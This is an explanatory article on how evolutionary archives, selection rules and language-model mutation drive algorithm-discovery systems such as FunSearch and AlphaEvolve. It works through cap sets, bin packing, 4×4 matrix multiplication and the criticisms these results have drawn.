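# Evolutionary archives in AI systems that discover algorithms and improve themselves

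## How variation, selection and an archive work together

An evolutionary archive is a collection of programs and their test scores from which a search for better programs can branch. A language model writes a changed copy of a program in the archive, an automatic test runs and scores the copy, and the system then adds the copy to the archive or discards it. Google DeepMind used this method in FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) to discover algorithms and mathematical constructions. Other researchers applied it to AI agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which edits its own code and tests the results. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help.

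### The loop

The search needs one working program to start from, often a poor one, and an evaluator, meaning an automatic test that runs any candidate and returns a score. Then it repeats these steps, sometimes millions of times:

1. A parent-selection rule picks a program from the archive.
2. The system puts the parent's code into a prompt, often with a few other archived programs for inspiration, and the language model writes a variant.
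3. The evaluator runs the variant and returns its score.
4. The system stores the variant with its score, or discards it if it fails the test or some rule of the archive excludes it.

Lecture notes from the University of Virginia (2026) present AlphaEvolve's version of this process in six statements of code. The model returns a "diff", a list of passages to find and replace, so it can change a large program without outputting all of it again.

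*Variation* is the step in which the system writes a variant of a parent program. *Selection* uses one rule to decide which programs stay in the archive and another to pick parents. The second rule matters as much as the first, because a system that stores every program but always picks the top scorer as the parent searches almost exactly as it would without an archive. A program's *lineage* is the chain of parents and children that leads to it.

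### Why keep a program that scores badly?

The simplest alternative is hill climbing, which keeps only the best program so far and replaces it whenever a variant beats it. This works if a series of small improvements leads to the best program. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes "deceptive" problems, on which hill climbing fails because the search has to pass through low-scoring solutions to reach better ones. *Without Miracles* (Cziko, 1995) gives the example of a blood-pressure drug that helps a little at a low dose and a lot at a high dose, but has little effect in between. Someone who raises the dose in small steps, and goes back whenever the result gets worse, settles on the low dose.

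In this invented example, a program must check whether any two numbers in a list add up to a given total. Its score is the number of lists it handles per second, and the search can reach only four correct programs.

| Program | Method | Score | Correct programs one edit away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (the start) | Compares every number with every other | 50 | B, D |
| B | Sorts the list, then compares as A does | 40 | A, C |
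| C | Sorts the list, then sweeps inward from both ends | 80 | B |
| D | A with a tidier inner loop | 55 | A |

The sweep is fast but gives correct answers only on a sorted list, so the sort has to come first, yet sorting without the sweep wastes time. A hill climber that starts from A, which scores 50, tries B and rejects it because it scores only 40. It then tries D, which scores 55, and keeps it. The only correct edit from D leads back to A, which scores lower, so the search stays at 55 however long it runs.

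An archive that stores every correct program soon holds A, B and D. Suppose one in five edits of B produces C. B is then a stepping stone, a program whose value lies in its descendants. If the system picks parents at random, each attempt has a 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15 chance of producing C, so it takes fifteen attempts on average. If the system picks parents in proportion to their scores, the chance of picking B falls to 40/145 and the average rises to about eighteen attempts. If it always picks the top scorer, it never edits B and so never produces C.

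The archive's drawback is that it spreads attempts across many programs. With 300 programs stored and parents picked at random, the same discovery takes 1,500 attempts on average, and most of them edit dead-end programs. The example also favors the archive, because sorting and then sweeping is a textbook method, and a good language model might well write C directly from A without needing a lower-scoring intermediate program. An archive helps less when edits are larger and better informed, so only experiments can show how much it helps in a real system.

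### Islands, elites and novelty

Evolutionary computing had several ways to protect stepping stones long before language models. One is to split the population into islands, subpopulations that evolve mostly apart and occasionally exchange members. A strong program on one island then can't crowd out everything on the others. If B and D are on separate islands, B competes only with programs on its own island. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both use islands. Two islands can still arrive at the same mediocre answer independently, so separating them doesn't guarantee diversity.

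MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in 2015, keeps the best solution it has found of each kind. The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The algorithm divides each feature into ranges to form a grid of cells, and each cell holds at most one solution, the best found so far for that cell, called an "elite". After filling some cells with random solutions, the algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of its elite, and measures the copy's features and performance. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a solution that performs worse. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy. Researchers call such methods quality-diversity algorithms because they look for good solutions of many kinds at once.

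Suppose the only feature in the example is whether the program sorts its list, which gives two cells. D ends up as the elite of the first cell. B keeps the second with its score of 40 because nothing else competes there, and the average wait for C drops to ten attempts. If the feature is instead the program's length, and all four programs fall in the same range, B is discarded as soon as it appears because A scores higher. MAP-Elites then gets stuck at 55, just as the hill climber does. The method protects the stepping stones that the user's chosen features happen to separate from better-scoring programs, and nobody knows beforehand which stepping stones those are.

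A copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, so progress on one kind of solution can start from another kind. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching, and they cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. Mouret and Clune's own results were preliminary, and they planned to redo them all before final publication. Switching might work because high performers have much in common. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) argues that elites which behave very differently are therefore still likely to have similar underlying designs. The main drawback of MAP-Elites, according to the same paper, is the large number of evaluations it needs.

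Novelty search goes further and ignores the score when it selects candidates. The user defines a distance between behaviours, the algorithm favours candidates that behave least like those seen before, and the search ends when one solves the task. Mouret and Clune report that this can beat score-driven search on deceptive problems but does badly when the space of possible behaviours is very large. Later systems tend to use novelty as one criterion among others. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine considers both novelty and score when it picks parents.

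### From random edits to language models

Genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computing that evolves programs, long relied on random changes to create variants. But changing a single symbol can break a program, whereas slightly changing a weight in a neural network usually changes the output only slightly. Character-level edits also leave far too many possibilities to try, as *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) points out. Practitioners therefore worked in small special-purpose languages in which a random change had a fair chance of making sense.

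In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced random mutation with a language model. This diff model was trained on edits that programmers had uploaded to GitHub with short messages describing them. Given a program and a message, it writes a plausible edit. In a first test, the team put up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a wrong modulus) into a short function that adds four bits and returns the sum modulo two, then measured how often a single mutation repaired them all. The classical mutation operator's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 trials. A diff model with 300 million parameters, small by present standards, did fix all five.

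Parity is a stock exercise, so that model may have seen the answer in training. The main experiment instead used Sodarace, a simulated world of two-dimensional walking robots that was absent from the model's training data. The diff model, run inside a MAP-Elites loop, started from one mediocre hand-written Python program and produced hundreds of thousands of programs that output working walkers. The message prompting each edit was "Changed make_walker function" 40% of the time, and otherwise a request to change the function's parameters or to make a small change. None of the messages indicated what would make a robot faster. The model supplied edits that a programmer might plausibly make, and selection steered the search toward faster robots.

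Later work gave the model more information to use. In *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024) formalised a version of genetic programming in which every evolutionary operator works by prompting a language model. AlphaEvolve's prompts include a description of the problem and feedback from earlier evaluations. In NVIDIA's AVO (2026), according to the University of Virginia notes, the variation step is an entire coding agent, which reads documentation, then tests and repairs its own drafts before it commits to a variant. The agent explored more than 500 directions and committed 40 versions over seven days of work on one piece of graphics-chip code.

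It remains hard to control how much a mutation changes a program's behaviour. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) observe that a tiny edit can change nearly everything a program does, while a long rewrite can leave its behaviour unchanged. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to mutate a plain-language description of a program at low, medium or high strength and then compile the description into code. For small and moderate changes in behaviour, these mutations preserved more of the parent's score than the alternatives did.

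### Campbell's "blind" variation

The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the general theory behind these systems in his 1960 paper "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes". He held that every real gain in knowledge, whether by a species, an animal or a scientist, depends at some level on a process that produces variants, selects among them consistently, and preserves the ones it selects.

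Campbell called variation "blind" when variants arise independently of the conditions they will have to meet. A correct trial is no more likely at one point in the series than at another, and no more likely than an incorrect one. Later trials also don't use the direction of an earlier error to correct it. Blind variation need not be random. Cziko gives the example of a thief who has to guess the four-digit code for a stolen bank card. The thief can try all 10,000 codes in order and still be blind, because a failed guess gives no hint about which code to try next. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) concedes having wrongly equated blindness with randomness in earlier work, and adds that Campbell gave examples of blindness where a precise definition would have helped.

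Scientists don't guess like the thief, as critics pointed out for decades. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, shows that much of the dispute arose because "blind" has several meanings. Biologists call mutation undirected, meaning that a mutation may be more frequent than its reverse, but never because it would be more useful. In 1974 Campbell adopted a weaker sense, "unjustified", which requires only that nobody knows in advance whether a trial will turn out worthwhile. A chemist who tests only compounds that resemble known drugs is guided in the biologists' sense, because the chemist chooses them for their expected usefulness, but blind in Campbell's later sense. Whether a language model's edits count as blind can also depend on which sense is used.

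Campbell's answer to the critics applies directly to program B. He discussed the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program by Herbert Simon and colleagues, which kept any step that made a formula look more like the goal and dropped the rest. In a passage that the blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) reproduces, he called such rules partial truths already achieved. He argued that they shrink the search but miss roundabout solutions that first lead away from the goal, and that anything new must still come from blind trials in the remaining space. In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell (2003) added that if a process is steered towards success in advance, the steering comes from either luck or earlier selection.

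Even if a system's foresight came from past selection, it is still foresight when the system uses it. Kronfeldner rejects three attempts to reconcile guided variation with the Darwinian picture, one of them as trivial. Simonton's account of blindness, which treats it as a matter of degree, is probably the most usable for judging machines. In this account, *v* ranges from 0 to 1 and represents how much the creator knows about a variant's usefulness before testing it. The closer *v* is to 0, the blinder the variant.

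### What the loop can improve

The same loop can work on quite different objects. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, it revises an external algorithm, such as a rule for packing boxes, and leaves the system that runs the search unchanged.

The other two objects are parts of the AI system itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a scaffold, which is the surrounding prompts, memory, tools and control logic that let the model act. The Darwin Gödel Machine revises its scaffold but not its model. Ren and colleagues note that scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse. Because a scaffold is mostly ordinary code and text, an archive can also store and branch it like any other program. Changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training, is slower but makes gains more stable. Lehman and colleagues'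 2022 method already allowed for this by training the diff model further on its own successful edits. They also used the evolved robots as data to train a new model that designs a walker to suit a given terrain.

An algorithm discovered for an external task can feed back into the system that found it. AlphaEvolve, for example, sped up code used in training Gemini, the family of models that writes AlphaEvolve's edits. Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserve the word "recursive" for gains that make a system better at producing further gains, so running a loop many times does not make it recursive. They find that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make the next ones, but that no study has yet established improvement that reliably accelerates.

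## FunSearch and the evolution of a single function

Google DeepMind published FunSearch in *Nature* in December 2023. In FunSearch, a language model repeatedly rewrites one short Python function, while people write all the code around it. Its best-known result is a cap set, a collection of grid points with no three in a line, that is larger than any mathematicians had found. In *FunSearch*, DeepMind's announcement, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) described the work as the first time a language model had been used to make a new discovery on a challenging open problem in science or mathematics.

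### Cap sets

The card game Set has 81 cards. Each card shows one, two or three identical symbols, which come in three shapes, three colours and three shadings. Three cards make a "set" if, in each of the four features, they are all the same or all different. Any 21 cards contain a set, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Humans on Unsolved Math Problem*, but it is possible to choose 20 that contain none.

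If the options of each feature are numbered 0, 1 and 2, a card becomes a point with four coordinates and a set becomes three points on a line. Three different points form a line if their values in each coordinate add up to 0, 3 or 6, so some lines wrap around the edge of the grid. A *cap set* is a collection of points with no three on a line. The cap set problem is to find how large such a collection can be when there are *n* features, and so 3ⁿ points in the grid.

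The case of two features is small enough to solve by hand. The nine points are 00, 01 and 02 in the top row, 10, 11 and 12 in the middle, and 20, 21 and 22 at the bottom. They form 12 lines: three rows, three columns and six diagonals, four of which wrap around. The points 00, 01, 10 and 11 are a cap set, because the third point on the line through any two of them contains a 2.

Five points are too many for a cap set. No row can hold more than two of them, so the three rows would have to hold two, two and one. Besides its own row, three lines pass through the lone point, and they cover all six points of the other two rows. The other four chosen points lie on these three lines, so at least two of them are on the same line. That line also contains the lone point, so all three of its points are chosen, which a cap set doesn't allow. The largest cap set therefore has four points.

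The problem soon gets much harder. *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (Holden, 2026) lists the records used in the table. Mathematicians have proved that the records up to dimension 6 are the largest possible.

| Dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points in the grid | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 | 2,187 | 6,561 |
| Largest known cap set | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

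The 512 in dimension 8 is FunSearch's. The previous record was 496.

### What people write and what evolves

A FunSearch user writes three functions, which *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) calls `solve`, `evaluate` and `priority`. (Jordan Ellenberg also co-wrote the *Nature* paper.) For cap sets, `priority` gives each point a number. `solve` sorts all the points by that number and goes down the list, taking each point unless it would complete a line with two points already taken. `evaluate` returns the number of points taken. FunSearch evolves only `priority` and keeps the rest of the program, the skeleton, fixed.

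The first version of `priority` can be trivial. Suppose it gives every point the same number, and `solve` tries the points in numerical order. In dimension 2, `solve` takes 00 and 01, rejects 02, takes 10 and 11, and rejects the rest. Those four points are an optimal solution. In any dimension, it keeps exactly the points without a 2. Dimension 8 has 2⁸ = 256 of those, half of FunSearch's record, so the search needs a function that puts the 6,561 points in a much better order.

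The skeleton's `solve` function never takes a point that would complete a line, so even a poor priority function yields a valid cap set, though a small one. Ellenberg and colleagues think FunSearch is most useful in such "hard-soft" settings, where a rigorous procedure constrains an imprecise function.

### How the archive feeds the model

FunSearch divides its archive into islands. *FunBO* (2024), a later project that copied the archive's structure, describes the sampling rule. The system first picks an island. It then picks a cluster of programs on that island, favouring clusters with high scores, and a program from that cluster, favouring short ones. Every four hours FunBO's version deletes every program, including any stepping stones, on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It then restarts each of those islands with one program from a surviving island.

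Each prompt contains two programs from the same island. The system sorts them by score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the header of an empty version 2 for the model to complete. If the new function runs and gives a valid result, the system stores it with its score on the same island. FunSearch used Codey, a code-writing model from Google's PaLM 2 family, and did not change its weights.

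*Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a critical review by the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), gives figures for FunSearch's best run on a related problem. The task was to build a large "admissible set", from which mathematicians construct cap sets in high dimensions. The starting function scored 1,161 below the optimum. The gap fell to 468 after 840 calls to the model, to 75 after 88,548 calls, and to zero after 1,732,100 calls.

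DeepMind also ran the same search with hand-written random edits in place of the model. That version needed more than a million variants to get within 800 of the optimum. The model's edits were less blind, in Simonton's sense, than the random ones, although the prompt gave it little besides two functions that had scored well. With the model, most of the gain came in the first thousand calls, and the last few points took more than a million.

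### Why search for a program?

There are about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 points from 6,561, according to *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later program-search system that matched the 512 record. Almost none of these choices are cap sets. A priority function of a few lines can describe a large set if the set has a regular pattern, and a small edit to the function can rearrange hundreds of points at once. Omar Fawzi, another co-author of the *Nature* paper, says in the lecture slides *FunSearch* (2026) that the cap set problem is very structured, which gives reason to hope for a structured solution.

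The 512-point set does have such a structure. Holden showed in November 2026 that, after a change of coordinates, it can be built from the classical 112-point cap set in dimension 6 by copying slices of that set into a larger space. Holden also found a record cap set of 1,104 points in dimension 9, up from 1,082. Two of the new set's three layers are copies of FunSearch's set.

DeepMind's team linked FunSearch's success to low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Davis objects that about 40 lines of code could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possible subset. That program would never finish, so shortness can't be the whole explanation. The useful functions also have to run quickly and be reachable through the edits the model tends to make, and nobody could have known beforehand that such functions existed for this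 problem.

It is also unclear how reliably the search finds large cap sets. Ellenberg and colleagues ran their own version eight times with each of seven models, at $0.50 to $20 a run, and the largest cap set they found in dimension 8 had 448 points, although some of the models might have seen the record program in training. These runs were small compared with a full FunSearch experiment, for which Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400. But spending more on one run didn't help with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A single $25 run reached at most 370 points, while eight short runs costing $4 in total reached 379 at best. Ellenberg and colleagues suspect that the model relies too heavily on its own earlier choices, which the archive keeps putting back into the prompt.

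### Packing bins

DeepMind also used FunSearch on online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The standard rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin with enough room. Here `priority` scores the bins for each new item. The figures below, which Davis reproduces from the *Nature* paper, are the percentages of bins used beyond the optimum.

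| Test problems | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR1 (uniform sizes, few items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 (uniform sizes, more items) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull sizes, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull sizes, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

In a uniform distribution, every size in a range is equally likely. The Weibull distribution here is roughly bell-shaped, with few very small items. FunSearch evolved a separate function for each distribution.

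Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why the functions do well. In the uniform problems, bins hold 150 units and items range from 20 to 100. If an item of size 60 arrives and the fullest bin that can hold it has 75 units free, best fit puts it there and leaves 15 units, too few for any later item. FunSearch's function uses a bin only if the item would leave at most 7 units, or more than 21, and opens a new bin if none qualifies. This uses fewer bins over a long sequence of items, but with fewer than 90 items, best fit does better on average.

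The advantage depends on the distribution. Sim and colleagues tested two of FunSearch's uniform functions and its Weibull function on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. Best fit came first overall, and one uniform function came second. The Weibull function used the most excess bins on every collection. This is not very surprising, because FunSearch had optimized it for one distribution, but it makes the function a poor general replacement for best fit.

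Herrmann and Pallez also dispute DeepMind's claim that the evolved programs tend to be interpretable. The Weibull function subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. Its behaviour depends on a threshold of about 21 units that appears nowhere in the code, and they found it only by experiment. They then wrote a simple rule with two adjustable thresholds, tuned in minutes on a laptop, that beat FunSearch's functions by 0.71% on the uniform problems and 0.12% on the Weibull ones. They concede that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them find theirs. Showing that one existed is a real contribution from FunSearch, though a smaller one than the "mathematical discoveries" in the *Nature* paper's title. They also found no earlier work on these particular distributions that FunSearch could have improved on.

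### Davis's criticism and the authors' account

Davis's main complaint is that the language model did less, and people did more, than the publicity suggested. People chose the problem and wrote the greedy algorithm and the evaluator. The model saw two functions and had to write a third like them, without being told what any of them were for. Davis argues that even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability would have had no chance to use that ability in this role. Consistent with this, DeepMind's later paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) lists among FunSearch's limits that it used small models, gained nothing from larger ones, and put only previous solutions in the prompt. Newer versions do describe the task. For example, the prompt in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) specified what kind of permutations the program should find.

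The *Nature* paper defended the fixed skeleton on the grounds that it leaves FunSearch "precisely the part that is usually the hardest to come up with", but Davis thinks a good new skeleton is harder to devise than a good priority function.

Later experiments support Davis at least on how much the skeleton matters. Ellenberg and colleagues looked for large sets of points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. When they rewrote `solve` to build only symmetric sets, the best result rose from 86 points to 96. The original version needed more computing to reach 96. Vicenzi, Christofferson and colleagues (2026), in *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions*, tried to split the numbers from 1 to *N* into five groups so that no group contained two different numbers and their sum. FunSearch with a greedy skeleton reached *N* = 195. A constraint solver,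 which can go back and change earlier choices, reached 207, though it also had hints from a known solution. But a more sophisticated skeleton doesn't always help. When Ellenberg and colleagues gave the evolved function access to the points `solve` had already chosen, the results got worse.

The clearest human contribution came after the first cap set results. For large *n*, the size of the largest cap set grows roughly like *c*ⁿ, where *c* is a constant. FunSearch raised the proven lower bound on *c* from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Ellenberg then noticed a symmetry in the code it generated that nobody had recognized, and the team restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. Davis calls this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit". Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap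 Sets*, has since raised the bound from 2.22175 to above 2.2292, more than three times FunSearch's total gain.

In DeepMind's announcement, Fawzi and Romera Paredes say that the user supplies the evaluator and a starting program, that the search begins from common knowledge about the problem, and that people spotted the symmetry and used it to refine the task. They present this as a model of collaboration. They also call the process a "self-improving loop", although FunSearch improves only the programs in its archive, not itself.

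Davis's charge of hype applies better to the press coverage and some of the quotations in it. *Technology Review* reported that DeepMind had used a language model to "crack a famous unsolved problem", but the general problem remains open, and FunSearch didn't show that 512 is the maximum even in dimension 8, as Alhussein Fawzi told *Nature*. The announcement mentions that the mathematician Terence Tao once called cap sets a favourite open question. Davis points out that Tao was mainly asking whether cap sets can fill a constant share of the grid as *n* grows, and that Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had already settled this in 2017.

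Davis has changed position on one point. In the 2024 review, Davis asked how many other problems DeepMind had tried and called FunSearch one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics. *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) accepts that FunSearch's successor gives "a clear positive answer" to whether the approach works on other problems. Davis still wants DeepMind to publish its failures and to say how much human time and how many attempts each success took.

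### What replaced FunSearch

That successor is AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025. It evolves whole files of code. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now lists FunSearch as "legacy". Researchers outside Google can use open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Omar Fawzi, for example, has used ShinkaEvolve with locally run models to search for short proofs of inequalities. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) keeps the archive and islands but replaces the single request to a model with an agent that runs its own experiments before submitting a program. Mathematicians still use FunSearch for small projects, partly because Ellenberg and colleagues released a version that needs no machine-learning expertise or large computer.

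## AlphaEvolve and the evolution of whole programs

AlphaEvolve can rewrite any part of a program that its user marks as editable, whereas FunSearch evolves one short function. AlphaEvolve's prompts can also explain what the program is for. When DeepMind presented the system in May 2025, it reported a new way to multiply 4×4 matrices, better answers to several open mathematical problems, and more efficient use of Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve had also sped up the training of the Gemini models that write its edits, which makes it a weak example of an AI system helping to improve itself.

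### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a complete program, which can be crude, and puts a comment line before and after each block that AlphaEvolve may change. The unmarked code stays fixed, like FunSearch's skeleton. The user also writes `evaluate`, a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The marked blocks hold the neural network and its training settings, and `evaluate` returns the classifier's accuracy.

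At each step, a component called the prompt sampler fetches a parent and a few other programs from the archive and puts them into a prompt with their scores. In the example, the prompt contains an earlier program with 79.6% accuracy, the parent with 86.2%, and a request for an idea to improve the parent. The user can add instructions, equations or whole research papers. The sampler can also vary the wording at random or include instructions written by a language model. AlphaEvolve evolves those instructions in a separate archive, a process DeepMind calls meta prompt evolution.

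AlphaEvolve uses two models to respond to its prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast, so the system can try many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produces a better one. Each response is a set of find-and-replace edits, or a full rewrite if the program is short. In the classifier example, the edits extend the network from three blocks of layers to six and replace the training algorithm with a close variant.

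Testing one candidate can take about 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve tests in stages. Each candidate starts with a small, quick test, and only those that do well go on to harder ones. If 90 of every 100 candidates fail a six-minute test, testing all 100 takes 1,010 hours instead of 10,000. But a stepping stone may fail the quick test and never reach the archive. A language model can grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity.

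Novikov and colleagues found that using several scores often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs that excel on different scores tend to work differently, so a prompt containing several of them leads to more varied edits.

AlphaEvolve's archive combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites. The white paper describes it in one paragraph, without giving the number of islands, the features that define the cells, or the exact rule for picking parents. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), on a later encryption project, mentions program length and code complexity as examples of features. Outsiders who want to rebuild AlphaEvolve have to work out the rest. The missing details may not matter much for the results, since the open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on five of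 nine test problems.

Novikov and colleagues compare the two DeepMind systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code that evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors or AI chips |
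| Scores | One | One or several |

Each sample can come from a much larger model and each test can take far longer, so the drop from millions of samples to thousands doesn't necessarily reduce the compute a run needs.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the matrices have entries a₁₁ to a₂₂ and b₁₁ to b₂₂, the seven products are:

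- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

The top right entry of the result is p₁ + p₂. The two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, as required. The top left entry is p₄ + p₅ + p₆ − p₂, the bottom left is p₃ + p₆, and the bottom right is p₁ + p₅ + p₇ − p₃.

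In Strassen's formulas, the a-factor is always on the left and the b-factor on the right, so the formulas still work if the entries are themselves matrices, for which AB and BA usually differ. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so the formulas multiply two 4×4 matrices with seven block products. Each block product takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49, compared with 64 for the usual method.

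The count leaves out additions because adding two large blocks takes far less time than multiplying them. A 4×4 method applied at five levels, to blocks within blocks, can multiply 1,024×1,024 matrices. Using 48 multiplications at each level instead of 49 reduces the total by about 10%.

Researchers already knew some methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but these don't work on blocks, so they can't be applied repeatedly in this way. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a method with 47 that does work on blocks, but only in arithmetic with the two numbers 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve found one with 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which include the real numbers.

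It did so indirectly, by evolving a search program. A method with *r* multiplications corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of *r* simple terms. The program looked for such sums by gradient descent, which means adjusting numbers in small steps to reduce an error. The evaluator ran each version of the program from several random starting points and scored it on the smallest *r* it reached and the share of runs that reached it. The evaluator also rounded the numbers to whole or half values, so that any method it accepted was exact.

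The models made 15 edits to a standard starting program, adding random noise, a penalty for numbers far from whole or half values, and other tricks familiar to machine-learning engineers. According to a comment in the evolved code, one edit made the initial values smaller to "encourage finding low-rank solutions", meaning sums with few terms. The model had some basis for expecting that edit to help, so it was far from blind in Simonton's sense, but the evaluator still had to test whether it helped.

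AlphaEvolve found algorithms for 14 matrix sizes that use fewer multiplications than the best previously known. For example, multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix now takes 63 multiplications instead of 66. AlphaEvolve only matched the records for 3×3 matrices (23) and 5×5 matrices (93). For some sizes, the results improved further when DeepMind's researchers added their own ideas to the starting program.

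Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon removed the complex numbers from the 48-multiplication method by a change of coordinates (*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, 2025). Their version uses only fractions and works in any number system that allows division by two. Their follow-up, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026), gives a variant with smaller rounding errors.

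The saving is modest in practice. The 2026 variant needs 284 additions and scalings for each 4×4 product, while Strassen's formulas, applied twice, need 198 additions. The variant uses fewer operations in total only when each of the 16 blocks is about 44×44 or larger.

DeepMind's claim to be first also needs qualifying, because Dumas and colleagues note that someone had already announced a similar result with 48 multiplications. Unlike AlphaEvolve's method, the earlier one can't be rewritten without complex numbers.

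### Open problems in mathematics

DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The improvements varied in size. In one packing problem, the side of the large hexagon needed to hold a given number of small ones shrank from 4.000 to 3.942, while a bound in a problem of Paul Erdős fell only from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

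The best-known of these results concerns the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in a plane and 12 in three dimensions. The largest known arrangement in 11 dimensions had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Such a result is easy to check because, if the spheres have radius 1, the evaluator only has to confirm that every outer centre is 2 units from the central one and that no two outer centres are closer than 2 units. This takes about 175,000 comparisons. The arrangement shows that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593, but does not give an upper limit.

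For most of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for an answer, whereas the programs FunSearch evolved for cap sets described the answer itself. Each program starts from the best arrangement found so far and has a fixed time to improve it, such as 1,000 seconds. One call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to do best early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments do best later. Progress accumulates both in the archive of programs and in the best arrangement that each program receives.

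Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, extended this work to 67 problems. The team included Terence Tao and DeepMind's Adam Zsolt Wagner. AlphaEvolve found the best known answers in most cases and better ones in several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. The team set out to report every problem it tried, including those it attempted only briefly, which partly meets Davis's demand that DeepMind publish its failures.

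For some problems, the team wanted a general rule rather than one good object, so it asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works at any size and scored each program on many sizes. One such problem concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The sets lie in a grid of *p* × *p* × *p* points, where *p* is prime and lines wrap around the edges, as they do for cap sets. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found Kakeya sets of at most ¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛ points. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The gain is small because the formula for the best earlier construction's size had the same two leading terms.

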